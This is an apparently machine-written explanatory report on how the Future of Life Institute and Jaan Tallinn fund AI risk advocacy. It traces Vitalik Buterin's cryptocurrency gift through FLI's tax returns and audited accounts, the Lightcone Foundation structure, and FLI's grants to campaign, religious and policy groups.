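# The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn as funders of AI risk advocacy

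## Who the two funders are and what kinds of advocacy they pay for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who was one of Skype's founding engineers, co-founded FLI and sits on its board. Both pay for AI risk advocacy, meaning work to change public opinion, law or company conduct because advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. FLI's money comes mainly from a very large cryptocurrency gift made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network. Tallinn gives tens of millions of dollars of his own money a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began work in 2019.

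### The Future of Life Institute before its endowment

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher who later worked at DeepMind; and Tallinn. They launched it on 24 May with a public panel at MIT. The topics ranged from synthetic biology and personal genetics to autonomous weapons, and Tallinn spoke about the long-term future of AI (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran the organisation at first, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*.

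In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed it. Elon Musk then provided FLI's first large sum, committing $10 million to such research. That summer FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that then shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 of this because it expected good proposals to go unfunded otherwise. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praises the result but calls FLI's all-volunteer model "somewhat risky", and notes that nobody with professional press experience had worked on the programme, which drew a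 fair amount of coverage. The field was small, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, helped review the first-round applications as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

According to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in its database of nonprofit filings, the institute received $201,329 in contributions in 2014 and between $2.1 million and $3.3 million in each of the next five years. Contributions fell to $481,825 in 2020. The institute reported no spending on salaries in any of the returns up to that year.

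FLI was already campaigning as well as funding research before Buterin's gift. In 2017, when it spent less than $2 million in total, it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, and rallied 3,700 scientists behind a UN treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons. FLI's own figure for the film's audience, given in *Our history*, is more than 100 million views across channels.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

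Tallinn, born in 1972, studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and wrote computer games before working on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then on Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates the sale of his Skype shares to 2009, while other biographies date it to 2005, the year eBay bought the company. He told Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. He was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work he warns about.

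Tallinn became interested in AI risk around 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, when he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. About a thousand essays were out of order on a shared blog, so Tallinn wrote software to sort them by date and annotate the links. He told this story in April 2026 to the physicist Stephen Hsu, who hosts the podcast *Manifold*. An unsolicited email led to a four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky, which Semafor places in an airport restaurant in San Francisco in March 2009. Tallinn was sceptical at the start. Kahn instead traces Tallinn's worry to his time as an investor in DeepMind, but it cannot have started there because DeepMind opened only in 2010.

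In 2012 Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. FLI was founded in 2014. Tallinn has served on its board since then and is now one of five directors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, which also records that he has given FLI money.

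For some years most of Tallinn's giving to organisations went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity co-founded by the mathematician Andrew Critch. When BERI decided to stop, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* announced that Critch would be in charge of moving the work to other teams. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch set up with Tallinn's support, took over much of it. SFF's first funding was a 2019 grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has a changing group of assessors evaluate them by a method called the S-Process, and recommends grants that donors then pay. Tallinn is its main donor, though Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also named on many of the grants for 2026.

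Both funders think AI could end in catastrophe because they expect people to lose control of it. Tallinn told Hsu that competition pushes companies to hand ever more of AI development to AI itself, until the systems can maintain and improve themselves without human help. People would then fare, he said, as other species have under human expansion. In its mission statement, FLI also covers biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and warns that mismanaged technology could bring humanity to the "brink of extinction".

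### Four things the money can buy

A donor with these fears can pay for technical research aimed at making AI systems safer or easier to understand, such as MIRI's. One of the 37 grants of 2015 went to MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein for a project on aligning the interests of superintelligent systems with human values. Such research is not advocacy, although the same donors often fund both and advocates rely on its findings.

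Policy work is directed at officials and includes briefings, testimony, draft rules and comments on bills. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, does this kind of work, and SFF recommended a grant to it in 2026. FLI also does policy work with its own staff. Tegmark testified on general-purpose AI in the European Parliament in 2022, and in April 2024 he briefed members of the AI task force in the US House of Representatives about deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people).

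Campaigning addresses the general public through open letters, advertising, petitions and coalitions. In January 2024, the campaign group Control AI joined FLI in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the youth network Encode Justice. Such a campaign may push for the same law as a policy team, but it influences legislators indirectly, by getting voters to care about the issue.

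Protest involves gathering in person, often outside the offices of AI companies. The best-known example is PauseAI, which organises demonstrations to demand a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Below, "pause groups" refers to groups whose main demand is such a halt. The SFF list for 2026 includes a recommendation of $1,017,000 from Tallinn to PauseAI Global, so protest is now a substantial item in his giving.

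Activities are easier to sort into these categories than grants are. One organisation may both lobby and run advertisements, and SFF's 2026 list gives the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support", which lets the recipient choose how to use the money. Any figure for how much Tallinn spends on public campaigning therefore depends on a judgement about what each recipient mostly does.

### Legal and financial terms

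FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to such a charity from their taxable income. In exchange it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby only within limits. The default limit is vague. The IRS, the federal tax authority, asks whether attempts to influence legislation form a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, and weighs money as well as the time of staff and volunteers. A charity that prefers a number can file a short form and choose the expenditure test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale, which depends on how much the charity spends each year on its exempt purposes:

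| Yearly spending on exempt purposes | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of that spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

Under this test, no charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Only a quarter of a charity's allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, in which a group urges the public to press legislators about a bill. This second limit is $250,000 for the largest charities (Political Law Briefing, 2026). A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that overspends heavily over four years can lose its tax exemption.

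The expenditure test lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than big ones. A charity that spends $400,000 a year can put a fifth of it into lobbying. FLI spent about $44.3 million on its programmes in 2025, so under the test it could use a little over 2% of that. But the limit covers only attempts to influence legislation. A film about the dangers of AI, or a letter asking companies to stop a line of research, does not count unless it also promotes or opposes legislation. A 501(c)(3) can therefore spend many millions on other advocacy without coming near the limit.

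Groups that want to lobby without this ceiling can organise under section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" organisations. They may also do some election work, as long as it is not their main activity, but their donors get no charitable deduction. A super PAC is a political committee, registered with the Federal Election Commission, that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it does not give to them or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), that group's own donors may remain undisclosed. A 501(c)(3) may not give to a super PAC.

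Most tax-exempt organisations file a public return, Form 990, with the IRS every year. It reports income, spending, assets and the pay of senior people. Groups with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version, and those with under $50,000 in revenue file only an electronic postcard, so these filings show almost nothing about the smallest advocacy groups. Organisations report political activity on an attachment, Schedule C, which they and the IRS must also make public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains.

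Two common arrangements make the grants harder to trace. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants, which the charity makes in its own name. SFF keeps one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose tax return lists grants from many such accounts together without tying each to a donor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Such a project normally files no Form 990 of its own. SFF could pay only charities, according to the 2019 notice *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, so it needed fiscal sponsors from the start. In the 2026 list, one sponsor, Ashgro, Inc., receives the money for five projects, including the training programme AI Safety Camp.

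An endowment is money that an organisation invests to pay for work over many years. In a strict endowment, the donor requires the organisation to preserve the capital. FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and refers to "funds functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for money that a board has itself chosen to set aside. The board can reverse that decision, so FLI can spend the capital as well as the returns.

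### What the records can show

Accounts and tax returns give totals. FLI's 2020 tax return shows that it received $481,825, but the public copy omits the donors' names. Its audited accounts for 2025 list $5.8 million for media and outreach and another $6.5 million for contract and professional fees, which could include payments to lawyers, film-makers or lobbyists. Grant lists provide some of the missing names and amounts. SFF's list names the donor and the receiving charity for each project, but its entries are recommendations, and the actual payments are recorded elsewhere, if at all.

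Neither kind of record shows the funders' motives. SFF lets its assessors go beyond the donors' stated priorities, and they sometimes do, so a grant under Tallinn's name is weak evidence that he favours the recipient's tactics or has even thought about them. Evidence of his and FLI's reasons has to come from interviews and published priorities, which are the funders' own accounts.

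## Tax filings and audited accounts: how a cryptocurrency gift became an endowment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025 and ended the year with $5.7 million in assets. One donor supplied 99% of its income. The notes to FLI's 2025 *Financial Statements*, whose auditor's report is dated 16 June 2026, identify the donor as the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity. FLI set up Lightcone in 2022 with part of what remained of Vitalik Buterin's gift. Tax returns and accounts trace much of the gift from 2021 onwards, but the recipients they name received only about half of what FLI gave away in 2022.

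### How the tokens reached FLI

Buterin received the coins he gave away as unsolicited gifts from their creators. The creators of Shiba Inu, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and whose price depends mostly on online enthusiasm), sent him roughly half the total supply. The creators of two similar coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, did the same, possibly to gain credibility from his name, according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story*. In a fuller account from March 2026, summarised in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026), Buterin said he thought the creators wanted to advertise that he owned half their coins, in the hope that Shiba Inu would become the next Dogecoin. The price soared in 2021, and his holding was worth more than $1 billion on paper.

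Vitalik Buterin wanted to get rid of the tokens before the bubble burst. To access them, he phoned his stepmother in Canada, who read him a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, and he added it to another he carried in his backpack. He exchanged what he could for ether, the Ethereum network's currency, and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He still had a very large number of Shiba Inu tokens, and gave half to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's fight against COVID-19, and half to FLI, which had shown him a plan covering all the major risks it worked on.

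Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its half. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because the quoted price of a thinly traded coin holds only for small sales, and anyone who tries to sell trillions of coins soon runs out of buyers at that price. Press estimates ignored this problem. When Buterin announced his transfer to the Indian fund in May 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) valued it at an estimated $1.2 billion for more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other tokens. FLI recorded a little over half that amount for its own share, so even the paper value of the two gifts depended heavily on when they were priced and which coins each one included.

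By Buterin's account, FLI sold its tokens for roughly $500 million, and CryptoRelief raised a similar amount from its half. The "$1 billion" in the headline of Malwa's article combines the two. FLI's tax return supports reading the $500 million as FLI's alone, because it shows that FLI still had $537.1 million at the end of 2021. FLI could not have held that much if the $500 million had been split between both charities.

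The gift was unconditional. Buterin has since criticised FLI's turn to political campaigning, but he has no formal means of changing how it spends the money.

### Why one gift has several values

Published figures for the gift include $665.8 million, $537 million and $500 million. They measure different things because of how charities account for gifts in kind.

Under US accounting rules, a charity records a donated asset as income at its fair value on the day it receives it. If the charity later sells the asset for less, it does not go back and reduce the gift. It records the shortfall separately as a loss on the sale. FLI therefore reported a very large contribution and a large loss in the same year. The 2021 return, as ProPublica summarises it, fits together as follows:

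| Item in the 2021 return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $670.5 million |
| Investment income | $2.6 million |
| Loss on sales of assets | −$123.6 million |
| Total revenue | $549.5 million |
| Spending | −$16.1 million |
| Surplus for the year | $533.5 million |

FLI began the year with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2.4 million. Adding the surplus brings the total to $535.8 million. Net assets at the end of the year were $537.1 million, according to the return, and the difference of about $1.2 million is probably a rise in the value of assets that FLI had not yet sold.

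The $665.8 million fits the value of the tokens on arrival. It is also close to total contributions for the year, of which about $4.7 million came from other donors. The $537.1 million is FLI's net assets at the end of December 2021, after it had sold assets at a loss and spent some of the money. Buterin's $500 million is his rough recollection of how much cash FLI raised. He had expected FLI to keep less than 4% of the tokens' original value. If all of the $123.6 million loss came from selling the donated tokens, FLI kept about $542 million, or roughly 80%.

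Of these figures, the year-end $537.1 million best indicates how much FLI had available for its work. The $665.8 million is too high, because FLI never had that sum in cash. But even the year-end assets could lose value if markets fell, as happened the next year.

FLI gave away little of the money at first. Its 2021 grants totalled $13.4 million and went to three organisations, according to the data site Intellispect's extract of its tax return. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, received $10 million "in support of FLI's mission". Improve the News Foundation received $3.25 million for "truth-finding tools", and The Future Society received $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act, then a draft law.

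### Losses and transfers in 2022

At the end of 2022 FLI's net assets were $11.6 million. It had lost or given away almost all of the $537.1 million within twelve months.

Part of the fall was a loss on investments. The tax return records a loss of $90.0 million on sales of assets, which brought FLI's total revenue for the year to −$85.6 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 gives a larger loss, $150.8 million, because it also includes about $60.8 million in unrealised losses on assets FLI had not sold. The return leaves these out of revenue. The larger figure, equal to 28% of FLI's net assets at the start of the year, is the better measure of what happened to the money. Neither document shows how much of the loss came from cryptocurrency and how much from shares, bonds or other investments that FLI had bought with the proceeds.

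FLI's grants, at $372.7 million, accounted for much more of the fall. FLI spent $5.1 million on its own programmes that year and $1.2 million on management. According to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), the programmes included a relaunched podcast and an open letter against nuclear escalation with more than a thousand signatures. Most of the grants identified in FLI's returns went to two new charities controlled by its own directors.

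The Lightcone Foundation, based in Sparks, Nevada, was the larger of the two. It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the web forum LessWrong. Its first tax return, for 2022, which the filings site Siviq reproduces field by field, shows contributions of $162,587,667, all from related organisations. The public copy omits the donor's name, but FLI's returns list a grant of exactly that amount "to establish the Lightcone Foundation". About $112.6 million came as publicly traded securities and the other $50 million apparently as cash.

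FLI also gave $25,025,000 to the Future of Life Foundation, which it created in the same year to develop and support new institutions. The foundation's 2022 return, also on Siviq, records the grant and no spending. Some commercial databases wrongly date both grants to 2025. The recipients' returns rule that out, as do FLI's accounts for 2025, which show only $26.7 million in grants to all organisations.

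The two transfers total $187.6 million, leaving $185.1 million of the 2022 grants unexplained. A little more can be traced through the list of grants that the commercial database Kindora extracts from FLI's returns. Three other US recipients named in the returns fit 2022: Improve the News Foundation with $2.95 million, Biocomplexity Survival Alliance with $1.1 million for a conservation project, and Good Ventures Foundation with $161,865 for an AI fellowship programme. The year is inferred from the number and total value of the grants in each year's return, because only one way of assigning the grants to years matches those figures.

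Including those three, the named recipients received $191.8 million. The remaining $180.9 million is almost half of what FLI gave away in 2022 and more than the grant to Lightcone. FLI's financial statements list only the total for grants and don't name the recipients.

A grant abroad is the most likely explanation. A US charity must name every domestic organisation it gives more than $5,000 to in a year. For organisations abroad, it must give the region, purpose and amount on its public return, but not the name. Small gaps are normal for FLI. Its accounts for 2023 show $9.9 million in grants, while the recipients matched to that year received $8.9 million. The gap for 2022 is nearly two hundred times as large, so one or a few big payments probably caused it. The 2025 accounts list Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Asia among FLI's related organisations, but they do not link either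 to a sum this large.

Some of FLI's smaller grants also seem to have reached recipients indirectly. FLI's *2022 Grants* highlights awards to the Foresight Institute, for a project on hopeful visions of the future, and to the AI Policy Hub at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither is among the five recipients that fit the 2022 return. FLI may have paid them from the $10 million it had placed with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation a year earlier. That money could cover a few awards but not $180.9 million, which is about eighteen times as much.

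By the end of 2022, investment losses over two years had reduced the $665.8 million gift by $274.4 million. Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation received $187.6 million, and $180.9 million went to recipients that are hard to identify. FLI spent part of the other $23 million or so on smaller grants and running costs and kept the rest. This rough accounting treats all investment losses as losses on the gift, which is nearly true because FLI owned little else.

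### How the Lightcone Foundation holds the money

Lightcone had no employees in 2022 and made a single grant. Its board had four members: Max Tegmark as president, Anthony Aguirre as secretary, Meia Chita-Tegmark as treasurer and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's board and ran the Future of Life Foundation. Lightcone's tax return lists only one of them as independent. FLI paid Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark that year, and Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. So besides giving away his own fortune, Tallinn was one of the four people responsible for this part of Buterin's money.

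In tax law, Lightcone is a "supporting organization", a charity that qualifies for favourable treatment because it exists to support another charity. Lightcone names the Future of Life Foundation as that charity. FLI's 2025 accounts list FLI under the same section of the tax code, 509(a)(3), and its mission statement, as reproduced in the grants database Grantable, begins with supporting the Future of Life Foundation. FLI, the oldest and best-known of the three organisations, founded the Foundation that on paper it exists to support.

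This arrangement matters for advocacy because a charity that gets nearly all its money from one source would usually count as a private foundation. Private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and they owe a penalty tax on almost any lobbying spending. Supporting organisations of Lightcone's type have no such payout requirement and may lobby within the limits for public charities. None of the accounts explains why FLI chose this structure, so it is unclear whether these rules were the reason.

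FLI calls part of Buterin's gift an endowment, but on its tax return Lightcone answers "no" to the standard question of whether it holds one, including one its board has chosen to set aside. Lightcone classes its entire $147.7 million in net assets as restricted by the donor, but that donor was FLI, a related body, and not Buterin, who had attached no conditions.

At the end of 2022, Lightcone held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and almost no cash. Its investments had lost $5.6 million in value since it received them, and it had given $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for its own donor-advised fund. Together, FLI and Lightcone had by then put $20 million into donor-advised funds, and their tax returns do not show who eventually received the money.

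### How Lightcone pays for FLI

Lightcone's later payments explain how FLI can spend freely while its own returns show hardly any assets. Kindora lists two grants from Lightcone to FLI, of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. It dates both 2026, which is again wrong, since the amounts almost exactly match the contributions in FLI's returns for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Contributions to FLI | Of which from Lightcone | From everyone else | FLI's spending | FLI's net assets at year end |
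|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.02 million | none recorded | $21,898 | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $4.25 million | $624,714 | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $21.05 million | $86,620 | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $45.2 million | $36,821 | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The 2024 row can be checked against an earlier version of the finance page on FLI's website, which put that year's income from individual and new donors at $85,000 and attributed the rest to "our endowment". The $85,000 is close to the $86,620 left after subtracting Lightcone's grant. The 2025 figure comes directly from the audited accounts, which name Lightcone and give its grants as $45,197,838.

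FLI's total assets of $6.3 million at the end of 2024 therefore understate its wealth. Lightcone sends roughly what FLI needs, and FLI spends it within the year. At the 2025 rate of spending, the $2.9 million in FLI's bank accounts that December would have lasted about three weeks. FLI's accounts cover FLI alone, so a reader who skips the note on related parties will miss the reserve that funds it.

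In 2023 FLI passed a further $6.5 million to Lightcone, judging by the grants in its tax return, and received $4.25 million back. The $6.5 million made up about two thirds of FLI's reported grants that year, leaving some $3.3 million for everyone else. FLI's total expenses rose only slightly, from $16.3 million in 2023 to $17.4 million in 2024, but the 2023 figure falls to $9.8 million without the payment to Lightcone. Measured from that lower figure, spending has grown nearly fivefold in two years.

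The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its finance page that it has received more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors and seeks to broaden its funding. The number of donations may well be right, but all donors other than Lightcone together gave $36,821 in 2025, less than 0.1% of FLI's spending. FLI states in its accounts that it did no fundraising that year, but mentions "limited" fundraising on its website. Either way, it does not need to persuade these donors of its strategy, because losing their donations would hardly affect its budget.

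### Spending in 2025

FLI's spending rose by 165% in 2025. The 2024 amounts below are approximate because the finance page for that year gives each category as a share of about $17 million. The 2025 amounts come from the audited accounts, grouped into the same categories.

| Category | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | about $8.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Contract and professional fees | about $2.2 million | $6.5 million |
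| Media and outreach | about $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Personnel | about $3.4 million | $5.0 million |
| Events and travel | about $0.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Office and other expenses | about $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | about $17 million | $46.2 million |

Grants, fees and media spending each roughly tripled, while staff costs grew by about half. FLI expanded mainly by paying grantees, contractors and media companies. Grants made up 58% of the total, and the next section covers the recipients.

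The accounts divide the $6.5 million for fees into $4.4 million for legal and professional services, $2.0 million for contracts and awards, and about $92,000 for accounting. They don't list lobbying separately, and some of it could be under payroll as well as fees. The media and outreach line is the clearest sign of campaigning aimed at the public, but it may include publicity for FLI's other work.

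FLI's spending is also harder to interpret because it shares people and bills, as well as directors, with related organisations. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for staff and other costs FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consultants. Another related body, the Beneficial AI Foundation, owed FLI $163,034. These sums are small compared with FLI's budget.

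### How much is left

Any estimate has to start with Lightcone, and the last balance firmly dated by its own return is $147.7 million at the end of 2022. Kindora lists total assets of $174.4 million without a reliable date, but judging by the other numbers on the page, the figure is probably from the end of 2024. The page also lists $34.1 million, apparently Lightcone's expenses for the same year. Expenses could have reached that total only in a year that included the $21.05 million grant to FLI, because all the other grants listed for 2023 and 2024 come to $24.9 million. FLI's return places that grant in 2024.

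If the date is right, Lightcone grew during 2023 and 2024 even though it gave away about $46 million. It would have needed around $66 million in investment gains or new gifts, beyond the $6.5 million from FLI. Two strong years for American shares could have produced most of this, since nearly 90% of Lightcone's money was in publicly traded securities. A new donor is also possible.

Lightcone then paid FLI $45.2 million in 2025. It also gave other organisations about $13 million in 2024. If it gave them the same amount in 2025 and its investments earned nothing, it had about $116 million left at the end of the year. If it gave only to FLI and its investments earned 15%, it had around $150 million. A range of $115 million to $150 million therefore seems reasonable for the end of 2025, provided the undated $174.4 million figure is correct.

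The payment to FLI alone took about a quarter of Lightcone's assets in one year, whereas a fund meant to last indefinitely usually pays out around 5%. FLI and the other recipients together draw close to $60 million a year. At that rate, Lightcone could continue for about two to three years from the end of 2025, or somewhat longer if its investments do well. FLI's directors may plan to cut spending later or find new donors. They may also have decided that the money will do more good now than in ten years, a natural view for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

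The wider group of organisations has more than Lightcone's balance. The Future of Life Foundation had $25.0 million at the end of 2022, and some of it may remain. FLI and Lightcone had put at least $30.8 million into accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation by the end of 2024, though an unknown part of that has since gone to other recipients. The largest uncertainty by far is the $180.9 million that left FLI in 2022. If it went to an independent charity abroad, it does not add to what FLI can spend. If a related organisation holds it, the reserve behind FLI could be more than twice the estimate for Lightcone alone.

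## Grant lists of the Future of Life Institute: which groups it supports

FLI gave $26.7 million to other charitable organisations in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. The recipients include youth organisers, a conservative family institute, religious groups, investigative journalists and a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. FLI's public lists include only some of its grants and account for at most about half of the money.

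### How FLI chooses recipients

FLI does not accept unsolicited funding requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* explains that FLI publishes calls for proposals and contests on themes it chooses, and outside groups compete for the money. FLI also pays partner organisations to help with its own projects, such as films on autonomous weapons, and its staff work closely with them. Most of its larger known grants follow neither route. FLI calls these institutional grants and publishes a selection each year. Because groups cannot request one unprompted, FLI must in practice pick the recipients or invite them to apply.

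All grantees have to work peacefully and lawfully. FLI refuses to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment.

Since 2021, FLI has also offered fellowships to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who study how to prevent advanced AI from causing an existential catastrophe. It runs the fellowships, which are named after Vitalik Buterin, with the Beneficial AI Foundation, a related organisation. A postdoctoral fellow in the US, Britain or Canada receives $80,000 a year and another $10,000 for research costs. In 2024 FLI added a PhD fellowship on AI governance in the US and China. It is not taking applications for any of these fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening.

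### From academic research to public engagement

FLI's first two grant programmes paid for research. The 37 teams chosen in 2015 worked in computer science, law, policy and economics (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). In 2018 FLI made ten more grants for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. FLI had little choice in how to spend the 2015 money because donors had given it for research, but it was free to choose what to fund with Buterin's gift.

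FLI still mainly funded research for a while after that gift. In 2022 it opened a $3 million programme on the effects of nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 research grants, totalling only $240,000, for using AI against specific problems, including poverty and disease. In 2024 it also offered $4 million for projects to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and it has made 13 grants under that call.

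The Future of Life Institute's next large call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million for public engagement, about twenty times the sum of the 16 research grants. Applicants had to educate a particular group about AI or organise the public at grassroots level. FLI preferred projects with professional organisers and wanted measurable goals. Its examples of suitable projects included "large-scale protests around imminent AI threats and lawmaker inaction", provided the applicants could show why a protest would succeed. Grants would range from $100,000 to $500,000. A project could last three years, but FLI committed funding only for the first year.

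FLI chose 14 projects. Two involve trade unions, including one by Blueprint for Free Speech, which planned to mobilise unions in Germany and Greece. Another organises parents around children's use of AI. The National Association of Voice Actors received support for a summit on AI and creative work, and the Young People's Alliance Education Fund for a bipartisan youth-led framework on AI. The Economic Security Project planned to challenge large technology companies through policy fights in Sacramento, California's capital. These names come from Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, an entry on a grant search site. The other projects include outreach to Buddhists, a corporate accountability hub and a dialogue between the US, China and the European Union on military AI.

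Most of these projects start from a concern the group already has, such as jobs or children. Two directly demand a halt. PauseAI US received $200,000 to campaign against building powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. This grant almost certainly came from the same call, because the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes it in the same words used for one of the call's 14 projects. The other project works to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and to win acceptance for an international moratorium on "scaling", the training of ever larger models.

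These grants seem inconsistent with a passage on FLI's general grantmaking page, apparently from its early years. There, FLI advises supporters of safer AI "not to impede the development of this new technology" and to fund safety research instead.

The whole call may have cost less than $5 million. Besides a grant to PauseAI US, the Future of Life Institute lists $242,981 for the Institute for Security and Technology, which is working with the group AI and Faith on teaching materials for religious communities. If the other 12 winners received similar amounts, the total was about $3.1 million.

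FLI has added advocacy to its funding while continuing to support research. Grants consistent with its 2024 tax return include $365,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and about $620,000 for university research on nuclear war. But the fellowships are closed to new applicants, so academics now have fewer ways to apply for funding.

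### The 2024 and 2025 lists by audience

The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists six institutional grants, and its *2025 Grants* lists eight. Both lists include only a selection of grants. The amounts below come from the recipients, tax returns and FLI's pages for individual grants. A dash means the amount is unknown.

| Recipient | Main audience | Year of list | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
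| Encode | Young people and policymakers | 2024 | $250,000 |
| Institute for Family Studies | Families and conservatives | 2025 | $550,000 |
| Faith Matters Foundation | Latter-day Saints | 2025 | $174,000 |
| HITRECORD | Film, television and online audiences | 2025 | — |
| Tarbell | Journalists and their readers | 2024 | — |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Newsreaders and policymakers | 2025 | $487,000 |
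| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | Researchers and policymakers | 2024 and 2025 | $1.5 million, then $1.95 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | Security experts and officials | 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) | Researchers and policymakers | 2025 | — |
| Talos Network | Future policy staff in Europe | 2025 | $129,000 |
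| The Elders | World leaders | 2024 | — |
| University of Virginia | Economists | 2024 | — |
| Foresight Institute | People interested in long-term futures | 2025 | $485,000 |

Encode, the youth network that joined FLI's campaign against deepfakes, lobbies policymakers and mobilises the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a $250,000 grant for general support, which Encode can spend as it chooses. FLI warned applicants to its open public engagement call that requests for general support were unlikely to succeed, so Encode, as an invited grantee, had more freedom than groups that won grants through that call.

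The Institute for Family Studies is a US research organisation concerned with marriage, parenting and child well-being. It received $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The grant is more than twice as large as Encode's. FLI emphasises that the institute's research attracts attention across the political spectrum, but its focus on family makes it well placed to reach conservatives, which AI safety groups have often struggled to do.

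**Religious communities.** The Future of Life Institute gave $174,000 to the Faith Matters Foundation for Organized Intelligence, a Utah initiative that brings Latter-day Saints together to discuss the ethical and spiritual effects of AI. The institute later offered up to $1.5 million through its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, with a deadline of 2 February 2026.

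Sixteen projects won grants. Eleven are Christian, with Presbyterian, Orthodox, Catholic, evangelical and Latter-day Saint leaders among them, and Organized Intelligence received another grant, for a conference and a multifaith council. Two are Muslim, one in Pakistan and one in the Middle East and North Africa. An African project works with both Christian and Muslim leaders, one project is Hindu, and one is Reform Jewish. If FLI spent the full budget, the average grant was about $94,000.

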